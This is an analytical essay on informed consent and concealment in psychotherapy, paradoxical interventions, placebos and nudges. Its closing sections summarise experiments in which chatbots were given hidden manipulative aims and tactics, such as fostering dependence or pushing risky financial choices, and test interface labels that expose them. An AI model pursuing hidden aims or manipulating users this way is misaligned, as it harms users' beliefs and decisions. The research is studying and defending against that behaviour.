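If hope helps people recover, discouraging information might hinder them. Beahrs and Gutheil warn that a therapist who dwells on the pitfalls of therapy may plant a negative suggestion, or frighten off a person in crisis who was already nervous about asking for help. Doctors call it a nocebo effect when a patient feels worse because they expect to.

The available evidence weakly suggests the opposite. Crawford and colleagues surveyed British patients about the negative effects of psychological treatment. Patients who could not say what kind of therapy they had received had about 50% higher odds of reporting negative effects, according to *Informed consent in psychotherapy* (Eberle, grosse Holtforth and colleagues, 2021). Those who felt they had been told too little beforehand were also more likely to report them. These are correlations, and as Blease and colleagues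 point out, therapists who explain little may be less competent generally. Patients who had a bad experience may also remember the preparation more negatively.

The risks of therapy are large enough to mention, and a surgeon would almost certainly disclose risks of this size. In the same survey, one patient in twenty reported lasting negative effects. According to Blease and colleagues, about 10% of patients get worse after long-term therapy, although it is unclear how many would have got worse anyway.

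Some therapists object, with some reason, that a client can understand certain methods only by undergoing them. In psychodynamic therapy, which looks for hidden conflicts behind a person's difficulties, neither therapist nor client knows at the start what will come up. A therapist can tell a new client that she may become furious with him for reasons that have more to do with her father, but when it happens months later, she may still think she is angry because he was late. Poppe, whom Eberle and colleagues quote, concludes that some of the consequences and elements of psychotherapy can be disclosed only after some of it has taken place.

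Nikola Biller-Andorno and Trachsel replied that "intrinsic uncertainty" is no reason to keep patients "out of the loop". People who spend money and time on a treatment, and who bear the risk if it goes wrong, have a right to certain facts before they commit. This seems right as far as it goes. A therapist who can't predict what will emerge can still describe the method, its cost, the evidence for it and the alternatives, and say that the rest is uncertain. Beahrs and Gutheil recommend sharing the uncertainty early, because it can become a basis for working together.

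Disclosure can also overwhelm people. A long list of possible events may spoil the first meeting with someone in distress. Beahrs and Gutheil add that the more complete a therapist tries to be, the more a client will feel betrayed by a rare event that the list left out. Blease agrees that there must be a limit, and sets it at what a reasonable person would need to know in order to choose.

The usual answer to both problems is to treat consent as a process. The therapist gives the essential facts at the start and adds to them as therapy goes on, especially when the method changes. Beahrs and Gutheil prefer a conversation, with notes on what the patient understood, to a signed form, partly because people forget or misunderstand what they hear in the first session. But a client who learns in the fourth month that her therapist's method is disputed has already paid for three months and may have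 grown attached to him. Eberle and colleagues therefore treat the continuing conversation as a supplement to consent at the beginning, not a substitute for it.

Blease also rejects the excuse that the science is too difficult for therapists to explain to clients. She argues that it is no harder than CBT theory, which therapists already learn and explain, and that doctors routinely summarise research for patients.

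### What therapists think and do

Surveys over several decades suggest that therapists tell clients much less than they ideally would. In earlier studies, most therapists discussed confidentiality, but few mentioned risks or alternatives. When Somberg and colleagues asked American therapists in 1993 why they left things out, some said that the information was irrelevant or that the client already knew it. Others feared that disclosing it would harm the client or the relationship. Some could not describe the procedure they were using.

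Therapists' opinions also vary by school of therapy. In a 1998 Austrian study, cognitive behavioural therapists put more weight on explaining methods and goals, while psychoanalytic therapists put more on the financial arrangements. Blease and colleagues report that psychiatrists and psychodynamic therapists seem especially doubtful that informed consent is feasible or important.

In the autumn of 2019, Eberle and colleagues asked 155 psychotherapists in Switzerland 20 questions about their attitudes to consent. They recruited by email through professional associations and training institutes, so they could not calculate a response rate. More than half of the participants were still in training, and therapists who treat children were overrepresented. The therapists rated how important it was to address various matters when obtaining consent, on a scale from "not important at all" to "very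 important".

In the study, 95% of participants rated information about confidentiality as rather or very important, and 93% said the same of treatment goals. The figure was 62% for risks, 48% for the treatment's empirical effectiveness, and 26% for personal information about the therapist. According to the study's summary, more than 80% rated information about effectiveness as important, but that matches the detailed results only if "neutral" answers count as "important".

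The therapists showed much more support for promoting hope. About 90% considered it important to do so during the consent conversation, and 80% wanted to promote positive expectations. The same share also agreed that the conversation influences what patients expect from therapy. Many of these therapists therefore seem to regard obtaining consent as partly a therapeutic technique. This may be harmless when the hope is realistic, but clients can't judge whether it is without knowing how well the treatment works, and the therapists showed only lukewarm interest in evidence. A therapist who follows Trachsel and Gaab would have to mention that the encouragement is part of the treatment.

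Some 37% of the Swiss therapists agreed that the way a therapy works can't be explained in advance and that patients can only experience it, while 47% disagreed. Only 13% advised against discussing risks at the start, and 12% advised against discussing alternatives that they did not practise. About 92% regarded consent as a continuing process.

These findings are about attitudes, and therapists may have given the answers that sounded most ethical. Three-quarters opposed leaving out the risks at the beginning of therapy, but they may not all mention them in practice, especially when a new client is distressed. Interviews with British trainees give some reason to doubt that they do. According to Eberle and colleagues' summary, some trainees said that they did not obtain informed consent at all, some had mixed feelings about it, and some were unsure whose job it was.

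### When software helps to write the reply

Until recently, a client could assume that a therapist's words were the therapist's own. Koko, an online service where people give one another emotional support, tested replies drafted by a language model and supervised by human helpers. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that the service had used the model, OpenAI's GPT-3, to help support about 4,000 people. Recipients rated these messages higher than those people had written alone, and replies arrived in about half the time. Morris nevertheless withdrew the feature. He wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy feels "weird, empty".

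Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that he had worded the announcement badly. He said that nobody had unknowingly chatted with GPT-3, that the helpers had chosen to use the tool, and that everyone had known about the feature while it was running. This settles what the helpers knew, but it is less clear what people asking for help understood when they read a reply. Morris's first account, in which people "learned" about the machine, is hard to reconcile with his second. He also gave no figures for the loss of effect, so the episode is only anecdotal evidence about disclosure.

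In September 2025, Laurie Clarke reported in MIT Technology Review on clients whose therapists had used chatbots without telling them. One man found out during a video session, when his therapist accidentally shared his screen. The therapist was typing what the client said into ChatGPT and choosing his responses from its answers. Another client wrote to her therapist about the death of her dog and received a consoling message that still had a line from the chatbot at the top, introducing a more human and heartfelt version.

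*As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits* (Lloyd, 2026) describes a national survey in which many American social workers reported using AI in their practice. Elisa Borah, who directs the centre that conducted the survey, said many use it for administration and documentation. Most respondents wanted clearer ethical guidelines, stronger protection for clients and more training.

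A client may reasonably care more about an AI-written condolence than an AI-written invoice. The condolence could have been as kind as anything the therapist would have written unaided, but the client presumably took it as a sign that her therapist had spent a few minutes thinking about her and her dog, which wasn't true. In the video session, the client also had no chance to object to a technology company receiving his words.

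The APA's draft would probably cover both cases. The clause on generative AI appears in a passage about public presentations, but it applies to "any professional work" in which the software contributed substantively or affected the psychologist's judgment. A therapist who picks his next sentence from a list ChatGPT just produced meets both conditions.

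## Can a therapist be right to hide the method?

Rules about consent generally rest on the assumption that a method still works when the client knows about it, which therapists who use paradoxical interventions have sometimes denied. In these interventions, the therapist appears to encourage the symptom the client wants to lose, for example by telling an insomniac to stay awake or a quarrelling family to keep arguing. Some therapists explain the reasoning beforehand, while others don't because they expect an explanation to spoil the effect.

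### Telling an insomniac to stay awake

Suppose Owen, a teacher, goes to bed at eleven and lies awake until two. Around midnight he usually starts working out how many hours he will get if he falls asleep right away. His therapist tells him to go to bed when he feels sleepy, turn off the light, keep his eyes open and try to stay awake without doing anything stimulating. When his eyelids start to close, he should gently tell himself to stay awake for another couple of minutes.

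Owen is invented, but his instructions come from Espie's *Paradoxical Intention Therapy* (2011), a protocol for therapists who treat insomnia. The reasoning is that sleep is involuntary, so trying harder backfires. Owen watches himself for signs of sleep, notices he is still awake and gets frustrated, which makes his body more alert. The instruction interrupts this cycle because he can hardly try to sleep while trying to stay awake. *Paradoxic Intention as an Adjunct Treatment to Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia* (Jansson-Fröjmark, Sandlund and Norell-Clarke, 2023) describes how Ascher and Efran tried it on five patients in the 1970s. Within two weeks the patients were falling asleep much sooner, and they reported trouble following the instruction because they fell asleep too quickly.

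Owen can benefit whether or not he follows the instruction to stay awake. If he tries to stay awake, he stops trying to sleep and will probably drift off. If he decides at half past eleven that the exercise is ridiculous and goes to sleep, he still gets the sleep he wanted. Even if he stays awake until two, he has lost no more sleep than usual and has done what he set out to do. Jansson-Fröjmark and colleagues suggest that lost sleep may itself help by making the patient sleepier later.

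### Telling a family to argue

Owen's treatment depends mostly on compliance, but family therapists have made more use of defiance. Allan Barsky, a professor of social work, imagines a social worker who tells a quarrelling family, "I would like to see how you argue." If they agree, they may feel absurd quarrelling on request in front of a stranger and decide to stop. If they refuse, they have already stopped, at least for the moment. Jay Haley, one of the founders of family therapy, would tell a fighting couple to pick a time and fight for three hours. If they did, they had at least begun to control when they fought.

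The family knows who is speaking to them and, roughly, whom the treatment is supposed to help. They hear every word of the instruction, but they don't know the method, the aim or what the social worker has inferred about them. The worker seems to want an argument but actually wants the arguments to end. The worker may also have concluded that the family tends to do the opposite of what it is told, and may be relying on that without saying so.

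A therapist can also give a false or misleading reason. Ascher and Efran told three of their five patients that observing their thoughts before sleep might show how to deliver the therapy more effectively. A therapist might use such notes, but Ascher and Efran didn't tell these patients the main reason for staying awake. Jansson-Fröjmark and colleagues consider this version of the therapy outdated, and later researchers have mostly used it as a comparison treatment.

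An explanation would probably help with Owen but could undermine the directive to the family. If Owen knows why staying awake might help, he has more reason to try it. If a stubborn family learns that the social worker expects them to rebel by getting along, they can defy that expectation by refusing to get along. In theory, then, the case for concealment is much stronger when a directive relies on defiance than when it relies on compliance.

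### Frankl's version

Viktor Frankl, an existentialist psychiatrist, introduced paradoxical intention in the mid-twentieth century. He told patients to produce their symptoms on purpose, hoping this would help them control the symptoms. Therapists in his tradition usually explain the idea to the patient.

In Espie's protocol, the explanation takes up most of the treatment. The therapist and patient first discuss how good sleepers do nothing in particular to fall asleep. The patient fills in a questionnaire about sleep effort twice, first as a good sleeper would and then for himself, and compares the answers. He may also try not to think of a white bear and find that he thinks of little else. The therapist suggests trying to stay awake only after this preparation. Espie warns against using the technique with patients who take instructions very literally, because it is meant to change their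 outlook as well as their behaviour. On this view, Owen would be badly prepared for the exercise if he didn't know its point.

The protocol does include some pretence. In a sample conversation, a patient says insomnia is affecting his work and his boss might notice. The therapist acts alarmed and asks whether he has thought about leaving his golf club or taking his children out of private school. The patient protests that things are not that bad, the therapist mops his brow, and they both laugh. The joke only works if the patient sees through the pretence, whereas the social worker who asks to watch an argument would rather the family didn't see through the request, at least not yet.

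In *Paradoxical Intention (PI) Combined With Hypnosis in the Rapid Treatment of Anxiety*, Hamburg (2026) describes explaining his method to one client but not to another. With Fran, a riding instructor who had attacks of nausea and panic, he drew a timeline of a panic attack to show why she should try to make the feelings worse. Panic symptoms are not under voluntary control, so people who fight them feel even less in control, while people who try to intensify them usually fail and calm down. With Emily, an executive who was afraid of flying, he used the same logic but gave her a paradoxical directive under hypnosis without showing her the timeline. He reports success with both women, but their problems and treatments differed too much to tell whether the explanation mattered.

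Hamburg thinks therapists have largely forgotten the technique. Cassiello-Robbins and Bullis (2026), in *Paradoxical Intention*, reply that it has survived under other names. For example, patients with panic disorder now breathe through a thin straw to bring on the shortness of breath they fear, and learn that they can tolerate it. In the treatment they describe, therapists first teach patients how avoiding an emotion can prolong the problem. If Cassiello-Robbins and Bullis are right, much of the paradox in current practice is disclosed to patients.

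### Haley's defence

In the 1950s, Haley worked with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, whose group became known for the idea of the double bind. A person in a double bind receives conflicting messages, cannot give a right answer and cannot comment on the situation. The group used the idea to explain schizophrenia, an explanation researchers no longer accept. A paradoxical directive resembles a double bind in which every response is right. When the therapist withholds the directive's purpose, the client also cannot easily comment on what is happening.

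Haley was a leading figure in strategic therapy, in which the therapist identifies a concrete problem, designs a task to change it and checks whether the task is working. He learned from the hypnotherapist Milton Erickson, who sometimes directed patients not to change. Psychotherapy Networker's *The Accidental Therapist* (2007) describes how Haley built on this by using people's tendency to rebel against authority. He would tell an overprotective mother to hover over her child even more, expecting her to do the opposite.

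Haley's defence starts from the claim that nobody can have a neutral conversation. In *Strategies of Psychotherapy*, he wrote that everyone takes part in "a struggle over the definition of his relationship with someone else". A therapist who says very little also influences the client. According to Psychotherapy Networker's *Behind the One-Way Mirror*, Haley regarded symptoms as power manoeuvres between people and thought the therapist should make them ineffective. If a boy's stomach aches determine whether his parents go out for the evening, a therapist who announces how she plans to treat the aches gives him a chance to prepare.

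Haley is probably right that therapists can't avoid influencing clients, but they can often be open about how they do it. Owen's therapist influences him just as much after explaining the exercise. To justify silence, a therapist must also argue that explaining the directive would stop it from working. Barsky argues this about a child who lights fires. A social worker might ask the child to light one during a session, expecting that permission will remove the appeal, or that the session will at least be a chance to teach safety. Barsky writes that if the social worker explains the purpose in advance, "it will not work". He offers no evidence for this, though it seems plausible for a defiant child.

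Porcel Medina and González Fernández (2005), in *Deception and Lying in Psychological Disorders and Their Treatments*, go further than Haley's argument requires. They think every self-respecting psychotherapy should include lying, because clients deceive themselves about their real problems and a therapist can use deception to counter this. One of their examples is a man who is afraid of lifts. He believes that gradual practice reduces his fear, but on their account his own decision to ride up starts the process. His therapist could tell him this, though, and he might well find it encouraging. Blease, who wants therapists to be candid about why treatments work, would presumably say that the therapist should tell him.

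Therapists still describe hidden directives as a standard tool. *Sexual Violence and Trauma in Childhood*, a case report on strategic counselling, distinguishes open tasks, which suit cooperative clients, from indirect ones that "hide their true goal" and suit clients who resist change. Under this rule, the most reluctant clients learn the least about what the therapist is doing. Some of them may be stuck, but others may resist for a good reason, such as doubt about the therapist's plan.

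### How well does paradox work?

Peluso and Freund (2023), in *Paradoxical Interventions*, pooled 17 studies that compared paradoxical interventions with a placebo or control condition, and 17 that compared them with other therapeutic methods. The effect was d = 1.1 against controls and 0.49 against other methods. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average outcomes, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual outcomes vary. If outcomes in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d of 1.1 means that the average client who received the paradoxical treatment did better than about 86% of the control group, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. A d of 0.49 means that the average client did better than about 69% of those treated with other methods.

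Comparisons between psychotherapy treatments often find little difference, so an advantage over other methods is unusual. This one deserves some suspicion because much of the research is decades old, and interest in paradox peaked around the 1980s. Hamburg searched for articles published this century and found fewer than 20, mostly about insomnia and mostly reviews of older work. Peluso and Freund themselves note a shortage of recent experiments and say researchers lack a way to track how therapists carry out the technique in a session.

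The verdict on paradoxical intention for insomnia depends heavily on the reviewer's standards. Jansson-Fröjmark, Norell-Clarke and three other researchers combined ten trials and found that people fell asleep much faster and woke much less often with it than with no active treatment. On some measures, it was moderately better than other treatments. But when the American Academy of Sleep Medicine last reviewed the subject, only two of five studies met its criteria for pooling. The academy rated the quality of the evidence as very low and did not recommend paradoxical intention as a treatment on its own.

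The therapist's skill may matter too. Ascher and his colleague Turner had found paradoxical intention as effective as two standard insomnia treatments. *Therapist factor in the treatment of insomnia* (Turner and Ascher, 1982) reports a repeat of the comparison with trainees as the therapists, in which only the standard treatments worked. Espie therefore describes paradoxical intention as an advanced technique, but Jansson-Fröjmark and colleagues think that nurses and physiotherapists might learn it fairly easily.

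Researchers have recently started running trials again. In *Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Online-Delivered Paradoxical Intention Therapy among Adults*, Ong, Lazar and Broomfield (2025) randomly assigned 26 people with insomnia symptoms to two online sessions of paradoxical intention or one session of ordinary advice on sleep habits. The paradoxical intention group put less effort into sleeping and reported sleeping better. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because each group had only 13 people and one had twice as many sessions as the other.

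These effect sizes compare paradoxical treatment with something else, not hidden paradox with open paradox, so they don't show that hiding the purpose helps. In one early trial, which Ascher and Turner report in *Paradoxical intention and insomnia*, patients told to stay awake received the "complete rationale" for doing so. A therapist can't cite good results from openly explained treatments to justify secrecy.

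### What family therapists thought

*The Use and Ethical Concerns of Therapeutic Paradox* (Hirschmann, 1986) reports a survey of American marriage and family therapists, sampled at random from their professional association. Of the 377 who replied (a 61% response rate), about three-quarters said they used paradox. Therapists who used it tended to be younger and more directive than those who didn't, and had fewer ethical concerns.

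Symptom prescription, in which the therapist tells the client to continue the symptom, was the most widely used type and the one that worried users most. They rated ordeals the most effective type but used them least. In an ordeal, the client has to do something tiresome whenever the symptom occurs, so that keeping the symptom becomes more trouble than losing it.

Among therapists who used paradox, 46% had no ethical concerns about it, compared with 25% of non-users. Some 18% of users worried about losing their clients' trust, and 32% of non-users were troubled by therapists manipulating clients. Respondents split about evenly on whether paradox involves deception. The split is understandable, since "paradox" covers both Owen's well-explained exercise and the request to watch a family argue.

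Hirschmann also asked about two of Haley's assertions. Of the whole sample, 78% agreed that manipulation is an integral part of psychotherapy. Among those who had used paradox, 82% agreed from their own experience that it works even when clients are aware of the contradictory directives. The second result weakens the case for secrecy more than the first.

That figure measures therapists' impressions, not clients' outcomes. It is also ambiguous, because a client may notice that an instruction is contradictory without knowing that the therapist hopes she will disobey it, and noticing something midway through treatment differs from being told beforehand. Therapists may also be more likely to remember aware clients who improved than those who laughed and ignored the task. Even so, therapists who used paradox had more reason than most to believe it needed secrecy, and the great majority thought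 it could still work if clients were at least somewhat aware of it. Haley's own assertion also suggests this. Experiments can test what happens when researchers deliberately disclose a technique.

### Who decides what the family needs?

A hidden directive can be wrong even if it works. Rachel Hare-Mustin, a psychologist known for her criticism of family therapy, warned of covert paternalism, in which a therapist decides what is good for clients and steers them toward it without their knowledge. Clients can argue with a therapist who openly tells them what to do for their own good, but they can't dispute an aim they don't know about.

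The problem is harder when there are several clients. Suppose a wife starts most of the quarrels because her husband does nothing around the house. A therapist who asks them to quarrel on schedule may stop the quarrels, which would suit the husband, without addressing the wife's complaint. If the therapist had said that the aim was fewer arguments, the wife could have replied that the arguments were not her main complaint. Disclosure would have been a check on the therapist's judgment as well as a courtesy to her.

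Wendorf and Wendorf defended family therapy's methods from a systemic point of view, in which family members continually shape one another's behaviour and the therapist joins them as another participant. On this view, it is misleading to single out one directive as something a manipulator does to a victim. The husband and wife already provoke and placate each other in ways neither fully notices, and they influence the therapist too.

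The description of families is convincing, but the moral conclusion is doubtful. Unlike the other participants, a therapist has training, a fee and a plan. Haley himself held that when therapy fails, the therapist is at fault and should not blame the client. Such a demanding standard makes sense only if the therapist has a good deal of control over what happens. A therapist who accepts that responsibility can't also offer the excuse that everyone in a family influences everyone else.

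In *The ethical use of paradoxical interventions in psychotherapy*, Foreman (1990) defines these interventions narrowly, as counterintuitive, coercive and dependent on the client not following them. The definition covers techniques that rely on defiance but leaves out much of Frankl's method. Foreman argues that such interventions go with a systemic psychology, which understands individuals solely through their relationships, and he asks which ethical principles are consistent with it. His rules are stricter than one might expect from that starting point. He concludes that paradox is ethical with resistant patients but requires consent, that its content should do good and avoid harm, and that therapists should prefer other techniques when possible and should not use paradox to assess a patient. He calls for research on whether following these guidelines makes paradox less effective, and says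 that early impressions are encouraging.

Requiring consent to a coercive method is less contradictory than it sounds if the client consents in general terms. A therapist might say, "I sometimes suggest tasks that seem odd, and I may not explain the reason until later. Are you willing to work like that?" The client then knows to expect concealment, though not in which task, and she can refuse or ask for limits. She gets much less information than clients normally receive about a treatment, but considerably more than the quarrelling family got.

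### Consequences and duties

Barsky sets out two ways of judging concealment. A consequentialist judges an act by its results, so hiding the purpose can be right if the directive works and its benefits outweigh its risks. A deontologist judges an act by duties, which for social workers include honesty, so good consequences don't excuse deception, especially when other methods are available.

The two sides may disagree less in practice than in principle. As Barsky points out, a consequentialist must ask whether the deception was necessary and consider what happens if the client finds out. The client may lose trust in this social worker and perhaps in all social workers. The symptom may also get worse, since a client told to continue it may simply do so. Barsky rules out paradoxical instructions that would encourage a client in acute crisis to harm herself, because she might take the words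 literally or feel mocked.

He also notes that the American social workers' code says practitioners "should" obtain informed consent and "should not" deceive, which he reads as leaving room for justified exceptions. This reading is debatable, since a code can use "should" for a firm obligation. Even if the code does allow exceptions, an exception would still need its own justification.

A social worker may claim that the client will be grateful afterward, but Barsky calls this paternalistic and prefers to find an approach that conceals less. If a man insists that he can stop drinking whenever he wants, the worker can suggest that he carry on for now and keep a record, to show that there is no problem. The worker hopes the record will change his mind. The man might guess this, and the worker has said nothing false. It would be more honest still to add, "And if the record shows something different,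 we'll talk about that." The man would then know nearly everything, and the exercise would still give him evidence about his own drinking. The risk is that he keeps drinking in the meantime.

### The conditions that defenders accept

Defenders of hidden directives have usually set conditions on when therapists may use them. The table lists the main ones.

| Condition | What it asks of the therapist | Who supports it |
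|---|---|---|
| General consent | Obtain agreement to this way of working, or a parent's agreement in the case of a child | Foreman; Barsky for the child's parents |
| Need | Use it with resistant clients, when an open method will not do | Foreman |
| Benefit to the client | Choose a directive for the client's good | Foreman |
| Low risk | Make sure that a client who follows the instruction literally comes to no serious harm | Barsky |
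| Consultation | Ask colleagues whether they consider the directive reasonable | Barsky |
| Accountability | Record the purpose, the risks, the alternatives and the reasons for the choice | Barsky |

In the case of the child who lights fires, several of these work together. The social worker explains the purpose and risks to the parents and gets their consent. The child lights the fire in the therapy session, where the worker can step in, and the parents receive guidance on keeping the child safe at home. Asking the child to light a fire at school would be too risky to justify, even with the parents' consent. The worker hides the plan from the child but not from anyone responsible for the child. An adult client usually has no one in the parents' position, so her own consent matters more.

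Not all defenders accept the condition of need. Fraser (1984), in *Paradox and Orthodox*, criticises the rule that paradox should be a last resort. He thinks an intervention looks contradictory only from within an orthodox theory, and that a therapist with a better theory may often choose it first. That may be a good reason to try an unusual task early, but it is not obviously a reason to hide the task's purpose. In Hirschmann's survey, 90% of users and 61% of non-users thought that significant resistance, together with the therapist's choice of intervention, was sufficient reason to use paradox. This test is weak because the therapist both chooses the intervention and decides who is resistant.

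Therapists also have little evidence for judging the risk. Jansson-Fröjmark and colleagues found only one study of paradoxical intention for insomnia that specifically looked for harm. Three of its six patients took longer to fall asleep, and the researchers wondered whether these patients had found it too easy to stay awake. A patient who knows the purpose of the exercise can report that it is having the opposite effect, but if he thinks he is collecting thoughts for his therapist, he might take his sleepless nights as a sign that he is doing it well.

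## Does a technique stop working once it is disclosed?

According to the necessity argument, a helpful technique has to stay hidden because it would fail if the user knew about it. Researchers can test this by measuring the result without the technique, with it hidden, and with it disclosed, but few studies have measured all three. Suppose that 20 of every 100 lonely users see a friend in a given week, and that Robin's reminders about good times with other people raise the number to 30. If the number fell back to 20 once the operator explained the reminders, secrecy would help ten people in every hundred. If it fell only to 28, secrecy would help two, and if it stayed at 30, nobody.

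The argument also depends on the technique benefiting the user. If Marta stopped staying up late once she learned about the fifteen-minute rule, the only loss would be some of the operator's revenue.

Most family therapists who had used paradox believed that it still worked when the client knew about it, but this was only their impression. Better evidence comes from experiments on placebos and on small changes in how people are offered a choice.

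### Placebos that patients know are placebos

In an open-label placebo trial, researchers give people a pill or spray with no active ingredient and tell them so. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) pooled 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants. Some had back pain, irritable bowel syndrome or depression, and others were healthy volunteers. The open-label placebo beat the comparison condition by 0.35 standard deviations, so the average person who took one did better than about 64% of those who didn't. The effect was larger in patients (0.47) than in healthy people (0.29).

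Nearly all of the benefit was in how people said they felt. The effect was 0.39 on self-reports but only 0.09 on objective measures, and the smaller effect could easily be chance. People who get nothing in these trials know it, and some may rate themselves lower out of disappointment. This weakness matters less for loneliness than for wound healing, because loneliness is a feeling. But the placebo trials give little reason for confidence about changes in behaviour, such as whether Marta goes back to her pottery class.

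Most of the researchers also went beyond disclosure and gave participants some version of a standard explanation, which says that placebo effects are powerful, that the body responds automatically, and that participants need to take the pills faithfully but don't need a positive attitude. Trials that included at least one of these encouraging points had an average effect of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for trials that included none, but the second group had so few trials that the difference may be due to chance. In seven comparisons, the control group received the same inert treatment with a technical explanation that avoided raising hopes. The people who knew they were taking a placebo did better than this group by 0.50, presumably because the researchers had given them a reason to expect improvement.

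Trachsel and Gaab conceded that disclosure might abolish the effect of expectations in therapy. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for self-reported symptoms, and Gaab is one of the researchers behind the new analysis. But Fendel and colleagues left out comparisons with deceptive placebos, so their result shows that an open placebo works better than no placebo, but not how much disclosure reduces the effect. They mention another analysis in which deceptive placebos had an effect of 0.26 on patients' reports, which is no larger than the open-label figure, but the patients and comparison groups differed.

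### Announced nudges

A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, meant to influence the decision without banning any option or altering the price much. The most common example in this research is a default, an option that takes effect unless the person picks another. In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark", and researchers have since tested this by adding a notice such as "we have preselected this option to encourage donations".

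In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 117 comparisons of announced and covert nudges from 23 publications. Announced nudges changed behaviour more than covert ones did, an effect they call medium-sized. Announcing a nudge had no clear effect on people's perceptions or intentions. The behavioural advantage disappeared when they looked only at the few studies that also had a group with no nudge. About 88% of the comparisons involved defaults, and all but two studies took place online or in a laboratory. The safest conclusion is that announcing a default rarely stops it from working.

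*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion but gives several reasons to distrust it. In several studies, only about half of the participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple multiple-choice question about the notice they had just seen, and a notice is unlikely to weaken a nudge for people who haven't taken it in. In one study, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out, and most of them recognised it as an attempt to influence them. The groups that were told about a nudge may therefore have known little more about it than the groups that weren't.

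A notice can also be a nudge. When Paunov and colleagues retested the wording of an earlier disclosure, it affected behaviour by itself, apparently more than the default did. Participants may have read it as a polite request. A nudge that does almost nothing will also seem to survive disclosure, because it has little effect to lose. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises an analysis of more than 1,600 nudge studies whose average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes.

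Disclosure did weaken some nudges. In one experiment that Michaelsen describes, announcing a default cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. In another, people choosing features for an imaginary apartment picked fewer luxury extras once they knew about the default, but just as many environmentally friendly ones. Disclosure also weakened a nudge toward a risky lottery. People seem readier to resist when they learn they are being steered toward something expensive or risky, though in the charity experiment they also resisted a nudge toward a good cause.

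### Measuring what a hidden aim does

Unlike a default, a chatbot can adapt its approach to each reply. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how far this can move people's beliefs. In it, 1,035 British and American adults each picked an everyday question they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. They rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, and rated the statement again.

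The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six versions of the chatbot. Four had a hidden aim and instructions on manipulative tactics. Two of these had a harmful aim, such as making the user dependent, and two had a prosocial one. The remaining two versions had no hidden aim. Half of the six versions also used a personal profile of the participant. In an illustration of the harmful kind, the chatbot tells a lonely user that, since it knows she is introverted, it can be the one place she comes to.

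People who talked to a chatbot with a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief. The paper also reports an average change of 15.7 points, but that figure counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. It is also debatable whether some of the beliefs are harmful. The statement for loneliness was that AI can provide emotional support, and a person who comes to agree with that has not necessarily been harmed. Nobody in the experiment learned about the chatbot's aim until afterward, so the results don't show how disclosure would change its influence.

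### How users wanted to hear about it

Kynnedy Simone Smith, who had worked on that study, then built DISARM with several of the same colleagues. This interface shows users a chatbot's tactics and hidden aims while they are talking to it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) began with 12 interviews of about 45 minutes each. Each participant talked to a manipulative chatbot with an early version of DISARM's notices, then reviewed the conversation with a researcher.

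Participants liked small tags directly under the flagged messages. One had felt pushed without knowing how, and said the tags made the pressure more apparent. Participants also wanted the manipulative phrase highlighted in the message, with details they could open when they chose. They mostly ignored a panel beside the chat that listed every tactic used so far, and found it overwhelming. Some saw the first warning before they had finished reading the message it was about. Most did not want repeated interruptions, though a few preferred earlier or more urgent warnings.

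When the chatbot was obviously manipulative, participants had little interest in the notices because they already knew the information in them. Smith and colleagues therefore made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment. The interviewees were all between 22 and 35, came from the researchers' own networks, and had or were studying for a degree, so other users, such as lonely pensioners, might well want something different.

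In the final version, a notice appears once in the middle of the screen, after the chatbot's third reply. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and introduces the tags, which label the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a message shows the phrase, the tactic, how it may be affecting the reader and its possible aim. A summary modelled on a nutrition label gives the share of manipulative replies and ends with what a healthier assistant would have done.

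### The DISARM experiment

In the main experiment, 488 American adults asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and always had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. Before each reply, it made a private plan that could include one tactic and one hidden aim. DISARM took its labels from these plans because a classifier that inferred the tactics from the conversation was unreliable. The experiment randomly assigned 238 people to see the labels and 250 to see an ordinary chat window.

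People without labels moved an average of 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, on the same 0–100 scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with labels, a 78% reduction. The 12-point gap is about half a standard deviation, which is large for an intervention that gave no instructions on how to respond. It appeared even though everyone had read three replies before the notice.

The 12-point difference is more informative than the 78% because nobody knows how much of the 15.3 points was due to manipulation. Participants chose from topics on which they had given low ratings for belief and confidence, and unusually low ratings tend to rise somewhat the next time, whatever happens in between. An ordinary chatbot might also have moved people a little, but the experiment had no group that used one. If 3 points would have occurred anyway, the labels removed nearly all of the chatbot's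 influence. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may also be reluctant to report that it changed their minds.

The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot more than how they talked to it. Agreement that it had good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, and people found its advice more biased. About 40% of the messages from people who saw the labels contained no resistance, and fewer than one in twenty confronted the chatbot about its motives. People were about six times as likely to dispute what it said, and some told it how to behave, as in "could you stop pushing the paid apps". Those who resisted more also tended to change their minds less, but they may have been harder to persuade from the start.

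After the researchers revealed the hidden aim to everyone, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the beginning. The belief that such assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among those who had seen the labels. Some of this distrust may be healthy caution, but a warning about one chatbot could also make people doubt an honest one.

### A notice that quotes the instructions

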